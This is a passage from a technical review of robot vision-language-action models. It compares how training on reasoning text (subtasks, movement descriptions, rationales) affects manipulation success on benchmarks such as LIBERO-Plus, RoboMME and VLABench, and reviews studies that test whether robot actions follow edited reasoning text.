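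Press Button is also the one task of the four where, as Lu and colleagues note, the count exists only in the ledger. The robot probably succeeds there because it can look up what it has written. Run-time text still matters on this task, but TacitVLA reads it one decision later than the explicit-reasoning policy does. Lu and colleagues did not include a policy that learned to predict subtasks but had no ledger, which would have shown how much the training contributes without the written record.

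#### What the record contains

Other work supports the view that Press Button depends on an explicit count. All eight policies that Chen, Wang and colleagues tested on it scored zero, including their own, which keeps a record of completed subtasks. Their policy failed because a single press changes the image so little that the policy couldn't tell when the press was over. When the simulator supplied that information, its success rate rose to 14%. *NativeMEM* (2026) describes a policy that stores compressed images of the past instead of words. It reached 5% when a separate system read the numbers for it, and 32% in an easier version with only one button. The task evidently involves other difficulties besides remembering what happened. WLA-0, a model that keeps a written ledger much like TacitVLA's, scored 74%.

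The ledger records what the robot set out to do, and an entry stays even if the attempt fails. On Press Button, TacitVLA's ledger matched the instructed counts in 99.7% of episodes, but the robot succeeded in only about 74%. In every failed episode, the ledger was correct and the number of physical presses was wrong. Someone who checked only the ledger would have judged nearly all the episodes successful.

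A written record seems to help only when the policy can't get the same information elsewhere. When Chen, Wang and colleagues removed the record of completed subtasks from their policy, it had to plan each subtask from the first image and the instruction. Its mean success rate on the same four tasks fell from 28.5% to 4.8%, and its success rate on Cover Blocks fell from 68% to 5%. Lu and colleagues' no-reasoning policy has no such record either, but it succeeds at Cover Blocks in 97.7% of cases. It receives the first image of the episode and an image from 32 movements earlier, which may be enough to show what it has already done.

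#### Counting with a visual memory

*RoboMME* (Dai, Fu and colleagues, 2026), the other memory benchmark, has 16 simulated tasks for a single arm. In the four counting tasks, the robot either repeats an action a given number of times, such as placing cubes in a bin, or presses a button when a moving cube reaches a target for, say, the third time. The other twelve test memory for hidden objects, for objects that someone has pointed out and for demonstrated movements.

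Every policy that Lu and colleagues trained on RoboMME can look back at up to 32 earlier images. This gives the no-reasoning policy a memory, and it counts far better here than on Press Button. When they trained the policies only on the counting tasks, the no-reasoning policy succeeded in 79.0% of 200 cases, TacitVLA in 89.5% and the explicit-reasoning policy in 86.7%. The ledger and the training on text together raise TacitVLA's success rate by 10.5 points, and reading the newest entry before acting appears to lower the rate by 2.8 points.

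After training on all 16 tasks, the baseline without reasoning scored 46.5% overall, TacitVLA 48.1% and the explicit-reasoning policy 45.8%. The explicit-reasoning policy's lower score is not good evidence that letting actions read the reasoning is harmful, because only the four counting tasks have any reasoning text. On those tasks it did slightly better than the baseline (81.5% against 79.2%), and it fell behind overall because of the tasks where it wrote nothing.

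The memory benchmarks are a weaker test of the effect of reading the reasoning than LIBERO-Plus for another reason. On RoboMME, the robot makes a new decision every 0.8 seconds, and a subtask such as picking up a cube usually lasts for several decisions. The last entry in TacitVLA's ledger will therefore often name the same subtask that the explicit-reasoning policy has just written out again. When both policies receive nearly the same text, there is little reason to expect them to differ much.

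### How far the equality holds

Lu and colleagues conclude that a policy whose actions never depend on the current reasoning "matches" one whose actions do. The spreads they report on the robot benchmarks come from testing the same trained network three times with different random seeds, so they don't include any variation from retraining the network from a new random start.

The RoboMME results suggest that such variation can be large. On the four tasks where the robot has to remember which object someone pointed out, TacitVLA succeeded 37.8% of the time and the explicit-reasoning policy 27.7%. No policy writes or reads any reasoning on these tasks, so reading can't have directly caused the 10-point gap. The gap must come from differences that arose in training, including chance, the indirect effects of the mask and a different value of λ. This makes it more plausible that the 9-point gaps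 on LIBERO-Plus could have arisen the same way. It also means that a tie within one point is partly luck, even if reading makes no difference.

Lu and colleagues trained every RoboMME policy with three values of λ, once on the counting tasks and once on all 16 tasks, which is the closest thing to repeated training. They had reported each policy's score at its best λ, which inflates every policy's score. The table below gives the full results as success rates in percent.

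| Training tasks | λ | No reasoning | TacitVLA | Explicit reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting only | 0.1 | 77.3 | 85.5 | 86.7 |
| Counting only | 0.01 | 79.0 | 89.5 | 84.7 |
| Counting only | 0.001 | 74.5 | 82.5 | 73.0 |
| All 16 | 0.1 | 43.6 | 44.0 | 43.5 |
| All 16 | 0.01 | 46.5 | 47.6 | 45.8 |
| All 16 | 0.001 | 44.0 | 48.1 | 43.8 |

TacitVLA beats the explicit-reasoning policy in five of the six comparisons and trails it by 1.2 points in the other. The explicit-reasoning policy beats the no-reasoning one in only two. This pattern would be very unlikely if reading the current subtask added several points on these tasks. Variation between runs could still hide a benefit of a point or two.

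The results may not carry over to larger models or real robots. The policies have between 2.5 and 3.9 billion parameters, and a larger model might write text that is more worth reading. All the tests took place in simulation except the comparison with recorded human driving. Chen and colleagues found their largest benefit from writing at run time, 17 points, on a real arm with a policy trained on thousands of tasks. LIBERO-Plus is a milder challenge because it changes the scene around a small set of familiar tasks. But real trials could also favor TacitVLA, because a grasped object can slip while a model writes, as Ganai and colleagues found.

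In *FOCAL-VLA*, a separate group (Gao, Wen and colleagues, 2026) used a similar mask on a real robot. They extended π0.5 so that its backbone learns to predict the current subtask in words, but nothing that represents a movement can draw on those words, which makes the mask stricter than TacitVLA's. The policy beat π0.5 on four tasks with a real arm. However, it also learned from two other networks, one that estimates the scene's three-dimensional shape and one that tracks how objects move, so the improvement can't be credited to the subtask text. The evidence still lacks TacitVLA's three-way comparison on a physical robot, with objects and instructions that the training data didn't cover.

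## Which kinds of reasoning supervision improve actions

In most of the experiments that point to training as the source of the gain, the model learned from several kinds of reasoning text at once, such as plans, subtasks and object boxes, so the results can't show which kinds improve the actions. A team from Xiaomi, Tsinghua University and other institutions tested each kind separately in *Revisiting Embodied Chain-of-Thought for Generalizable Robot Manipulation* (June 2026). The team also built ERVLA, a VLA that learns from reasoning text but acts directly at run time.

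### Describing the task or describing the movement

ERVLA's training data consists of 978,743 robot recordings (2,592.5 hours) from five public datasets. For each recording, a large vision-language model wrote the goal, the plan, the subtasks and the reason for each subtask. A program computed the movement description from the arm's recorded motion and used the camera's geometry to mark where the gripper was in the image and where it went next. An object detector drew boxes around objects.

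The comparison of these fields used a simpler policy than ERVLA. The simpler policy starts from Qwen3-VL-4B, a vision-language model with 4 billion parameters, and writes the chosen fields before it outputs its action as tokens. Each version was trained on 5,000 VLABench demonstrations, and some were first pre-trained on BridgeData V2 with the same fields. The first row of the table gives success rates without reasoning text, and the other rows give the change in percentage points.

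| Reasoning text | VLABench only | After BridgeData pre-training | After BridgeData pre-training with dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.0% | 25.2% | 25.2% |
| Goal | −1.2 | −0.8 | −0.6 |
| Plan | −0.8 | −0.5 | −0.3 |
| Subtask | −0.6 | −0.7 | −0.5 |
| Reason for the subtask | −1.0 | −0.9 | −0.6 |
| Movement ("move left 4 cm, keep gripper open") | +4.1 | +2.0 | +1.9 |
| Gripper position | −0.7 | −5.6 | −0.8 |
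| Point trajectory (the gripper's next positions in the image) | +4.8 | +1.4 | +3.0 |
| Object boxes | −1.4 | −6.1 | −1.0 |
| Subtask, movement and point trajectory | +7.4 | +3.7 | +4.4 |
| All eight fields | +8.2 | +2.5 | +4.0 |

The fields that describe the task don't help on their own, but their small losses could be chance. Scores on VLABench's five tracks are all multiples of 0.2, which would fit 500 trials per track, or 2,500 in total. The standard error of a difference would then be about 1.1 points. The gains from movement and point trajectories are roughly four times that.

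Both useful fields come from the demonstrator's future motion. "Move left 4 cm" is a coarse version of the action the policy must produce next, and a point trajectory is the same motion in the camera image. The result therefore better supports teaching a model its action in a second form than teaching it to reason about the task.

ERVLA argues that the high-level fields become useful once they are combined with motion, but its results don't establish this. Subtask, movement and point trajectory together add 7.4 points, while the separate gains from movement and point trajectory sum to 8.9. The experiments did not include a policy trained on those two fields without the subtask, so the subtask may have contributed nothing.

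The results are also oddly uniform. Training on all eight fields raised success by exactly 8.2 points on each of the five tracks, which test things as different as common sense and unfamiliar textures. The goal field lowered it by exactly 1.2 points on each. With 500 trials per track, chance should make such changes vary by two or three points even if the true effects were identical. The paper does not explain this uniformity, and the exact sizes deserve little weight until another group reproduces them.

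In a second comparison in the same paper, with the same backbone but a different training recipe, the full set of fields raised the VLABench average from 24.4% to 28.2%. This gain of 3.8 points was smaller than the 8.2 points in the first comparison, and changes on single tracks ranged from a loss of 5.2 points to a gain of 10.4.

That comparison covered nine backbones, and the benefit depended heavily on which one the policy started from. Averaged over the five tracks, the same labels raised the score of Qwen3-VL-8B, the strongest vision-language model in the set, from 18.0% to 30.0%, but lowered the score of PaliGemma-2-3B, one of the weakest, from 19.5% to 14.0%. A weak model's text may be wrong too often to help, or the model may have too little capacity to learn both the text and the actions.

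The field ablation also mixes the two routes from text to action. A policy always trained to generate text before its action also generates that text at run time, so a field can score badly because the model generates it incorrectly, even if learning it improved the backbone. This may be why the results seem to conflict with TacitVLA's. TacitVLA's LIBERO labels describe the objects and name the next step, the kinds of content that failed on VLABench, yet learning them added 5.3 points on LIBERO-Plus. Its action expert has no access to the text, so mistakes in the text do no direct harm. The ablation would need a masked version of each policy to show which fields are worth learning when the robot never generates them.

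### How noisy labels do harm

Object-box supervision reduced performance only slightly when the policy trained on VLABench alone, where the simulator supplies accurate positions. It reduced performance by 6.1 points after pre-training on BridgeData, where the boxes come from a detector whose output can jump between nearly identical frames. ERVLA calls the resulting damage "CoT contamination".

Suppose the detector puts the left edge of a mushroom's box at any of five neighboring positions, at random, while the mushroom sits still. The image gives no clue which position the label will use, so the model can do no better than assign each a probability of one fifth, and its loss on that number can't fall below log 5, or about 1.6. If the other three numbers in the box jitter independently in the same way, the minimum for the whole box is 6.4. The model can only get below this by memorizing accidental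 details of individual frames, which changes the backbone features its actions depend on. If the policy also generates the box at run time, a wrong position becomes part of the input to its action.

Reasoning dropout, which removed the text from half of the examples in this test, reduced the loss from object boxes to 1.0 point and the loss from gripper positions from 5.6 points to 0.8. The team thinks dropout makes the policy less dependent on text that may be wrong, but dropout also halves the number of examples with noisy labels, which could explain part of the improvement. Leaving the text visible but counting its errors at half weight would help separate the two explanations.

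Noise can't fully explain the results, because gripper positions and point trajectories rely on the same geometry. In the team's labeling pipeline, a point trajectory is the gripper position computed at several later moments. After BridgeData pre-training without dropout, the current position lowers performance by 5.6 points, while the future positions raise it by 1.4. Perhaps a noisy label still helps when it contains information about the next action, while the current position mostly repeats what the robot's joints already provide.

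The ERVLA team responded by labeling boxes on only some of the frames and omitting them where the detector was unsure. The data for ZR-0, the masked model from *Training Vision-Language-Action Models with Dense Embodied Chain-of-Thought Supervision*, takes the opposite approach. An automatic pipeline labeled 96.8% of about 60 million frames with a scene description, an assessment of progress, a plan, a list of subtasks, boxes around the relevant objects and the action itself as tokens. ZR-0's action expert can't attend to any of these labels, so label errors can affect its movements only through the backbone's features. Its high LIBERO score suggests that dense automatic labels don't have to ruin a policy with this design, but it doesn't show which of the six fields helped.

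### More reasoning data can lower success

For the policy that writes text before action tokens, the ERVLA team found that errors in the labels mattered more as the amount of data grew. They pre-trained the policy on progressively larger mixtures of labeled recordings, with dropout each time, then trained it on VLABench. The table gives the average change on the benchmark's five tracks, compared with no pre-training. The recording counts are sums of the dataset sizes in the paper.

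| Pre-training data | Labeled recordings | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|
| BridgeData V2 | 43,807 | +0.6 |
| The above and Fractal | 130,510 | −0.4 |
| The above and MolmoAct | 138,412 | −1.1 |
| The above and DROID | 213,094 | −3.1 |

Scores on all four LIBERO suites fell as well, by 1.6 to 2.4 points with the largest mixture.

The team blames the order of the output. Each action token depends on all the text before it, so an error in a coordinate can cause an error in the movement. That text also varies in length and quality because the datasets differ in their cameras and labeling errors. ERVLA, which computes its actions in a separate network, improved steadily with more labeled data.

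This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate it. The mixtures added robots and styles of movement along with reasoning text, and the experiment had no comparison policy pre-trained on the same recordings without the text. That policy's scores might have fallen too. ERVLA also differs from the failing policy both in whether it reads text and in how it produces actions, and Yin and colleagues' results with DeepThinkVLA suggest that the way a policy decodes actions can matter a great deal.

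### What ERVLA owes to its reasoning labels

ERVLA pairs Qwen3-VL-4B with an action expert. It also has an extra action-prediction branch, which the team calls a choice policy. At special positions added to its input, the backbone proposes five candidate action chunks and estimates the error of each. Training improves only the candidate closest to the demonstration:

L_choice = the smallest value, over the five candidates, of |candidate − demonstrated action|

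where the difference is averaged over all the numbers in the chunk. Because it penalizes only the best candidate, the model can keep several reasonable movements in play instead of averaging them. The robot doesn't execute these candidates. The branch exists to make the backbone learn about actions, and the action expert can't read the positions where it makes its predictions.

ERVLA succeeded in 86.9% of cases on LIBERO-Plus. The team also trained versions without the reasoning labels and without the branch:

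| LIBERO-Plus success rate | With the action-prediction branch | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| With reasoning supervision | 86.9% | 61.9% |
| Without reasoning supervision | 70.8% | not tested |

In ERVLA, reasoning supervision adds 16.1 points when the branch is present, three times the gain Lu and colleagues measured for TacitVLA on the same benchmark. The difference could come from ERVLA's much larger labeled dataset, its movement labels or its stronger backbone. Adding the branch to a model that already has reasoning supervision gains 25.0 points.

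Without a result for ERVLA with neither reasoning supervision nor the branch, we can't tell how reasoning supervision affects an ordinary policy. If the two gains added up, that version would score 45.8%, and reasoning supervision would add 16.1 points with or without the branch. But OpenVLA-OFT, a different model that also has neither, scores 69.6% on LIBERO-Plus. If the missing version of ERVLA scored the same, reasoning supervision would lower success by 7.7 points in a policy without the branch.

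Another result makes the branch look less essential. With the branch removed, success rose from 61.9% to 76.5% when the team also stopped the action expert's training signal from changing the backbone. Much of the damage from removing the branch therefore seems to come from the action expert's changes to the backbone. Training on reasoning text might limit this damage by preserving the backbone's language ability. If so, plain captions of the robot's camera images could provide some of the same benefit. Training a version on captions instead would show how much of the 16.1 points depends on the reasoning itself.

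The pattern is similar on VLABench, where ERVLA scores 53.2%, compared with 40.9% without reasoning supervision and 39.2% without the branch. None of these tests compares ERVLA with a version that writes its text at run time, so they measure only the value of the training.

The real-robot trials add little evidence on this question. ERVLA succeeded in 55% of 100 attempts and π0.5 in 53%. ERVLA's largest lead, 42% against 31%, came on indirect instructions such as "put away the object that is not a fruit". With 25 attempts per policy, that gap is smaller than its standard error of about 13 points. π0.5 also learned to predict subtasks, and the trials included no version without reasoning supervision.

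### Matching the meaning of a sentence

Training a robot policy to generate reasoning text may not be the best way for it to learn from that text. *Reasoning Without Inference Cost* (Chinese University of Hong Kong, September 2026) compared several ways of using the same reasoning text, including its own method, Latent Semantic Scaffolding (LSS), which aligns the policy's representation of a movement with an encoding of the text.

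Their base policy, H-RDT, has 2 billion parameters and represents the coming movement as 16 vectors (lists of numbers), each covering a few frames. A separate language model, T5, converts the reasoning text into another vector, *e*. During training, a small network *g* translates the policy's vectors into the same form as T5's. In the pooled version of LSS, the policy averages its 16 vectors into one, *z*, and compares it with a single vector for the whole explanation. The extra loss is

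L_LSS = 1 − cos(*g*(*z*), *e*)

The cosine is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles, so the loss falls as the movement's representation aligns with the text's. The total training loss is the usual action loss plus 0.1 times this loss.

The per-phase version keeps the order of events. It divides each demonstration into approaching, gripping, rotating and withdrawing, and gives each phase its own sentence. The policy then compares each of its 16 vectors with the sentence for the phase in which it falls:

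L_phase = average over *i* of [1 − cos(*g*(*z*ᵢ), *e*ₚ₍ᵢ₎)]

where *p*(*i*) is the phase of vector *i*. Training leaves out the roughly 5% of vectors that straddle two phases.

The researchers recorded 500 demonstrations of a person adjusting a bottle, and had Gemini explain the physical reason for each phase. They trained the policy on these human movements first and on 50 simulated robot demonstrations afterward. (Chen and colleagues' text-first recipe also beat joint training on LIBERO-90.) Each policy then made 100 attempts with the simulated robot. For a success rate *p*, the standard error with 100 attempts is

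√(*p*(1 − *p*)/100)

which gives the ± figures below.

| Use of reasoning text with the human demonstrations | Success rate (%) | Difference from no reasoning (points) |
|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 79 ± 4.1 | – |
| Text as an extra input | 71 ± 4.5 | −8 ± 6.1 |
| Model predicts the text | 74 ± 4.4 | −5 ± 6.0 |
| Pooled LSS | 85 ± 3.6 | +6 ± 5.4 |
| Per-phase LSS | 90 ± 3.0 | +11 ± 5.1 |
| LSS with the plain instruction as its target | 58 ± 4.9 | −21 ± 6.4 |

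Only two of the five differences from the policy without reasoning exceed two standard errors. Per-phase LSS probably helps, and aligning movements with the plain instruction clearly hurts. The gain from pooled LSS could be chance, and so could the apparent harm from giving the model the text or having it predict the text. The 5-point gap between the two versions of LSS could be chance too, since it is only about one standard error. The standard errors cover variation between attempts but not between training runs.

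Per-phase LSS did best on two other tasks, scoring 54% on shaking a bottle and 26% on moving a can to a pot, compared with 45% and 20% without reasoning and 39% and 19% with pooled LSS. Over all three tasks, per-phase LSS beats no reasoning by 8.7 points, or 2.5 standard errors, while pooled LSS and no reasoning are practically tied. The gain therefore seems to depend on linking each part of the movement to its own part of the text.

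Most of the gap between the plain instruction (58%) and pooled LSS (85%), which the paper cites as proof that the content of the target matters, is damage from the instruction target. That damage accounts for 21 of the 27 points, and only 6 are improvement over using no target. All 500 human demonstrations show the same task, so the instruction probably hardly varies, and training pulls every movement toward nearly the same vector. That could blur differences between movements that the policy needs. But the small network *g* could instead learn to output that vector for any input, without affecting the policy.

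A more useful control would replace each sentence with only a phase name, such as "grip", because the per-phase version teaches the model both which phase a movement belongs to and why the movement makes sense. If the names alone worked equally well, the explanations would be unnecessary.

The researchers also froze the main network after the pooled LSS stage, so that robot training could not change it, and the policy then failed every attempt. Freezing preserves whatever LSS put into the main network's weights, so if anything the failure shows that those weights aren't enough to control a robot. It doesn't confirm, as the researchers claim, that the benefit of LSS lies in those weights and not in the discarded network *g*. A simpler explanation for the failure is that the frozen network had learned to predict 48 numbers describing human hands, while the robot needs 14 numbers for its own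 joints. A network trained without LSS might fail just as completely when frozen, but the researchers did not test one.

The weak result for predicting text may not apply to VLAs, because their backbones can already produce words. H-RDT's main network is not a pretrained language model, so it has to learn to do this from very little data.

### Showing the text and supervising it

A VLA can learn from reasoning text by writing it or by reading it while learning to act. *EgoLAP* (Zha, Grover and colleagues, October 2026) uses a separate random switch for each. Its model learns from robot recordings and first-person videos filmed by people. It has a 2-billion-parameter backbone and an action expert that can't read any of the text. The backbone learns only from predicting text, because the action expert's training signal doesn't change it.

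The backbone is mainly trained to predict a "language action", a description of the next second of motion such as "move forward 5 cm, close gripper". A program computes it from the recorded motion, much like ERVLA's movement field. For some recordings, Gemini also wrote a rationale. In one example, the gripper is holding the nozzle of a pump bottle, and the rationale is that the robot must control the downward push to avoid tipping the bottle.

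Each example with a rationale has two switches, each on with a probability of one half. The first places the rationale before the language action. The second makes the model predict the rationale's words, but has no effect unless the first is on.

| Share of examples with a rationale | Rationale shown | Rationale supervised | What the backbone practices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | no | no | Predicting the motion directly |
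| 1/4 | yes | no | Using a rationale to predict the motion |
| 1/4 | yes | yes | Writing a rationale and using it |

With *B* and *C* equal to 1 when the first and second switches are on, and 0 otherwise, the text loss for one example is

L_text = −[*B* · *C* · log p(*r* | *c*) + log p(*m* | *c*, *r* if *B* = 1)] / (*N* + *B* · *C* · *M*)

Here *m* is the language action, which has *N* tokens, and *r* is the rationale, which has *M* tokens. The switches are meant to keep the backbone from overfitting to the rationales. Only 32% of each training batch comes from datasets with rationales, so the model is trained to write them in at most 8% of its examples.

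Even so, the rationales had a large effect. Zha and colleagues compared policies with and without them in 1,400 simulated episodes and 52 trials on a real two-armed robot. They repeated the comparison with two other targets for the backbone, FAST and OAT, which encode movements as special tokens instead of words. The table gives success rates in simulation and average task progress on the real robot, in percent.

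| Backbone's action target | Simulation, no rationale | Simulation, rationale | Real robot, no rationale | Real robot, rationale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language actions | 16.4 | 38.3 | 44.5 | 80.1 |
| FAST tokens | 1.6 | 8.7 | 35.2 | 26.1 |
| OAT tokens | 2.7 | 3.3 | 18.0 | 25.6 |

None of these policies generates any text at run time, so the 35.6-point gain on the real robot comes entirely from training. Most other studies have found a much smaller effect from reasoning supervision. Part of the reason may be that the backbone here learns only from text, so better text influences it more than in ERVLA or ZR-0, where the action loss also trains the backbone.

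Zha and colleagues did not test the two switches separately. Every version with rationales was shown them in half of the examples that had one, and the language-action and FAST versions were supervised on half of the rationales they were shown. The large gain could come from writing rationales, using them or the combination. Chen and colleagues' LIBERO-90 results suggest the combination. Training EgoLAP with *C* fixed at 0 would show whether it needs to write rationales at all. Keeping the second switch on whenever a rationale appears would show whether supervising only half of them helps.

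The rationales did help far more when the action target was also in words. Zha and colleagues think the rationale and the language action form a single line of thought, from why a motion makes sense to what the motion is. But the two texts also overlap, since Gemini was given the correct language action when it wrote each rationale, and many rationales repeat the direction of the movement. The model may benefit from the physical explanation or from learning the same motion in two wordings. Zha and colleagues argue that Gemini's access to the correct action can't explain the gain, because the FAST and OAT policies trained on the same rationales and gained less. This doesn't rule out a benefit from the repeated wording, since a repeated direction is easier to connect with "move down 2 cm" than with an arbitrary token.

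A separate test suggests that training on rationales changed how the backbone represents images. Zha and colleagues used the backbone's features to match images of a robot at work with the most similar image of a person. The person was using the same skill, such as folding or placing, in 76% of cases with rationale training and 51% without. This fits the view that reasoning supervision improves the representation, but it doesn't show that the change in representation caused the better actions.

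Zha and colleagues also replaced the rationale with the kind of content that ECoT uses: the subtask, boxes around objects and the gripper's next five positions in the image, all placed before the language action. Success in simulation fell to 5.3%, compared with 16.4% for the policy with no reasoning text. Adding the rationale to this content raised success to only 14.4%.

This conflicts with ERVLA's finding that the gripper's future path was the most useful single field. The boxes could be the cause, since they also did harm in ERVLA's tests. The backbone could also be the cause, because EgoLAP starts from a PaliGemma model, and PaliGemma-2 was one of the backbones that did worse with ERVLA's full set of labels. Length may matter too. If the composite text uses the same loss formula as the rationales, a longer text gives each word of the language action a smaller share of the loss. Neither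 team tested the future path alone on the other's backbone, so it is unclear whether the path is good supervision in general or only for some models.

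## Whether actions follow the reasoning when it is written

Researchers can test whether a robot acts on its reasoning text by changing only the text. Suppose a policy has written "pick up the bowl" and a researcher replaces "bowl" with "wine bottle". The arm should go for the bottle if the policy acts on its text, and still pick up the bowl if it doesn't. This test is relevant to the dispute because a correct subtask can help at run time only if the action depends on what the text says.

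### Using the text and gaining from it

A policy can depend on its text without being any better for it. With *c* for the instruction and image, a policy uses its text if

p(*a* | *c*, *r*) ≠ p(*a* | *c*, *r*′)

for at least some pairs of texts *r* and *r*′. It gains from reading its text if it also succeeds more often than a matching supervision-only policy.

Suppose a policy succeeds in 97% of trials when it reads its own text, 97% when it reads nothing and 70% when a researcher gives it a wrong text. The 27-point drop proves that the policy uses the text, but reading its own text does not raise its success rate. DeepThinkVLA comes close to this pattern on ordinary LIBERO tasks, where Yin and colleagues found that random text hurt it far more than no text did.

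A policy could also benefit from generating text without using its content, if the text helped only by adding computation. Interventions on a trained policy can't measure what it learned from its reasoning labels, because they leave its weights unchanged.

### When the instruction and the reasoning disagree

*Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (Trinh, Azam and colleagues, 2026) tested DeepThinkVLA with an instruction and a reasoning text that named different objects. The policy suits this test because it writes new reasoning text before every ten movements, and researchers can replace that text before the policy computes the movements.

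The researchers created the disagreement with a program that replaced each object name it found in a text with another from a list of 29, using the same replacement for a given name throughout the text. "Turn on the stove" could become "turn on the cream cheese box". They applied it to the instruction or the reasoning on LIBERO-Goal, the LIBERO suite in which ten different tasks share one scene. The table gives the success rate at the original task, over 600 episodes per condition.

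| | Correct reasoning text | Wrong reasoning text |
|---|---|---|
| Correct instruction | 97.3% | 76.5% |
| Swapped instruction | 59.3% | 11.5% |

In the 76.5% condition, the researchers swapped the names in the text the policy had just written. In the 11.5% condition, the policy wrote its text from the swapped instruction, so the text contained the same error. In the 59.3% condition, the researchers ran the model twice at every decision. They gave the first run the correct instruction, kept its text and discarded its action. They gave the second run the swapped instruction and the first run's text, and the robot executed the resulting action.

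Correct reasoning text adds 20.8 points when the instruction is correct and 47.8 points when the instruction is wrong. A correct instruction adds 38.0 points when the reasoning text is correct and 65.0 points when the reasoning text is wrong. Both inputs clearly influence the robot, and the instruction seems to have more influence. That ranking is tentative because the researchers drew new replacement names for each episode when they swapped the reasoning, but only one set per task and random seed when they swapped the instruction.

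Trinh and colleagues wrote down their analysis plan before they ran the 59.3% condition. Their main test compared it with the 11.5% condition, task by task. Success rose on all ten tasks, by between 10.0 and 86.7 points. If the text made no difference, each task would be as likely to get worse as to get better, and the probability that all ten improved would be

(1/2)¹⁰ = 1/1,024 ≈ 0.001

The 95% confidence interval for the average recovery runs from 31.7 to 63.8 points.

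They had also predicted that correct text would bring success to within 5 to 15 points of the normal rate, but it remained 38.0 points below. They had hypothesized that the policy uses the reasoning, not the instruction, to choose which object to act on, and they report that the prediction failed. Without that prediction, they could easily have presented the 47.8-point recovery as proof that the text controls nearly everything.

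The recovery could come from removing the misleading text, supplying the correct text, or both, since the researchers made the two changes at the same time. Testing the swapped instruction with no text would separate the two effects, but the study did not include that condition. If the policy succeeded in 40% of episodes without text, the correct text would account for only 19 of the 48 points. The policy could plausibly do better with no text than with misleading text, because the swapped instruction keeps the verb "turn on", which fits only the stove in this scene.

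The 600 episodes also contain at most 30 different swapped instructions, one for each task and seed. Many of them name an object that isn't in the scene. An instruction that named a different object that was in the scene might affect the robot's actions more, relative to the text.

Wrong reasoning may be more likely to redirect the robot when it names an object that is present. In five recorded episodes of the stove task, the instruction was correct but the researchers had swapped the names in the reasoning. The robot turned on the stove in all three episodes whose text named an absent object, such as a moka pot. In the other two, the text named the cream cheese, which was on the table, and the robot went for it. Five episodes are too few to prove much, but the average loss of 20.8 points may understate how far a plausible wrong text can redirect the robot.

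None of these results shows that DeepThinkVLA gains from its own reasoning. Correct text rescued the policy by supplying the original instruction, which was otherwise missing from the computation. In normal use, the policy already has that instruction.

### Why one suite accounts for most of the effect

Before this experiment, Trinh and colleagues swapped the names in DeepThinkVLA's reasoning on all forty LIBERO tasks but left the instructions correct. Most of the resulting drop in performance was on LIBERO-Goal.

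| Suite | What the instruction has to settle | Loss of success (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Which of ten goals to pursue in the same scene | 19.3 |
| Spatial | Which of two identical bowls to put on a plate | 6.2 |
| Long | Very little, because eight of the nine scenes have only one task | 4.7 |
| Object | Which object to put in a basket | 3.2 |

(The loss on Goal differs slightly from the later 20.8 points because the researchers had rebuilt their software in between.)

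All ten LIBERO-Goal tasks start from the same scene, so the image can't show which task to do. Whether the robot should open a drawer or move a bowl is clear only from the words, so wrong words can hurt performance a lot. On the Long suite, by contrast, a policy can learn during training that a particular kitchen always goes with putting moka pots on the stove. The small loss on the Object suite may have a similar cause. The instruction is supposed to determine the object, but each task has its own scene, so the policy could learn which object goes with each scene.

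This explanation is reasonable, although the suites differ in other ways and the researchers did not test it statistically. It also fits the results of Yin and colleagues, in which random text lowered performance by far the most on the suite with varied goals. A real kitchen is more like LIBERO-Goal than like the other suites, since people ask for many different things in the same room.

How strongly the written reasoning affects actions also depends on the model. Trinh and colleagues cite *TRAP* (2026), which paired reasoning texts with instructions for other tasks. In those trials, one policy, GraspVLA, carried out the task in the reasoning 94.2% of the time and never the one in the instruction. Trinh and colleagues also cite a correction experiment by Zawalski and colleagues, in which human feedback on the reasoning raised ECoT's success on its hardest tasks from 32% to 80%.

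### Corrections that leave success unchanged

*When Reasoning Helps Action*, a Stanford study from October 2026, also tested DeepThinkVLA and found that the written reasoning had much less influence on its actions. The researchers distinguished whether a policy's reasoning can be corrected from whether correcting it changes the policy's behavior as intended. In one experiment, they replaced the reasoning text in the same 100 simulated episodes while keeping the instruction correct. The last column of the table gives the share of edited action chunks in which the gripper command differed from the original run.

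| Text the policy received | Success rate | Gripper commands that differed |
|---|---|---|
| Its own | 86% | – |
| Correct description of the scene | 89% | 19.1% |
| None | 91% | 18.6% |
| Gibberish | 90% | 22.2% |
| Claims about holding an object reversed | 87% | 26.7% |
| Object identities changed | 87% | 25.8% |
| Spatial claims reversed | 88% | 24.2% |
| Intended action reversed, such as "grasp" to "release" | 91% | 18.8% |

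Deleting the text changed 18.6% of the gripper commands, so the text evidently has some effect. Changing "grasp" to "release" should affect the gripper more than any other edit, but it changed about as many commands as deleting the text and fewer than gibberish did. None of the edits detectably changed how far the gripper moved toward the target object, and the largest average difference was 1.3 millimeters.

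The percentages may overstate the direct influence of the text. The robot acts on each new command, so an early change can put it slightly ahead of or behind the original run. It may then close the gripper at a different moment, which counts as a different command even if the later text had no effect. The study did not include a control that reworded the text without changing its meaning, which would have shown how much disagreement any small edit causes.

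In a larger experiment, the researchers corrected the reasoning while DeepThinkVLA was writing it. They trained a separate model to predict whether an unfinished text would turn out to be correct, using labels from Claude Opus 5, a general vision-language model. When the prediction fell below a threshold, their method, TRUST, adjusted the probabilities of the ten likeliest next tokens:

new p(*w*) ∝ p(*w*) · exp(β · [*g*(*w*) − average *g*])

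Here *g*(*w*) is the predicted log-odds that the text will be correct if token *w* comes next, and β is 10. A token whose log-odds are 0.2 above the average therefore has its weight multiplied by *e*², or about 7.4.

TRUST made the text more accurate. The share of correct claims about whether the robot was holding something rose from 69.3% to 90.2%, and the share of correct action choices rose from 68.8% to 85.9%. But the success rate on 1,509 LIBERO-Plus episodes went from 78.9% to 78.3%. The outcome changed in 145 episodes, with 68 failures becoming successes and 77 successes becoming failures. If each change were equally likely to go either way, the two counts would typically differ by about 12, so a difference of 9 is not evidence that more accurate text helped or hurt.

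The researchers also found that the fingers rarely moved as the text stated. When the text called for grasping or releasing something, the fingers moved more than 2 millimeters in the stated direction in 9.0% of the following chunks. They moved the other way in 14.9% and hardly at all in 76.1%.

The 9.0% figure is a poor measure of whether actions follow the written reasoning. About 81% of all the texts mentioned an intention to grasp or release, but many tasks require the gripper to close once and open once. Most of these texts must therefore refer to a later grasp or release, so the fingers should not move yet.

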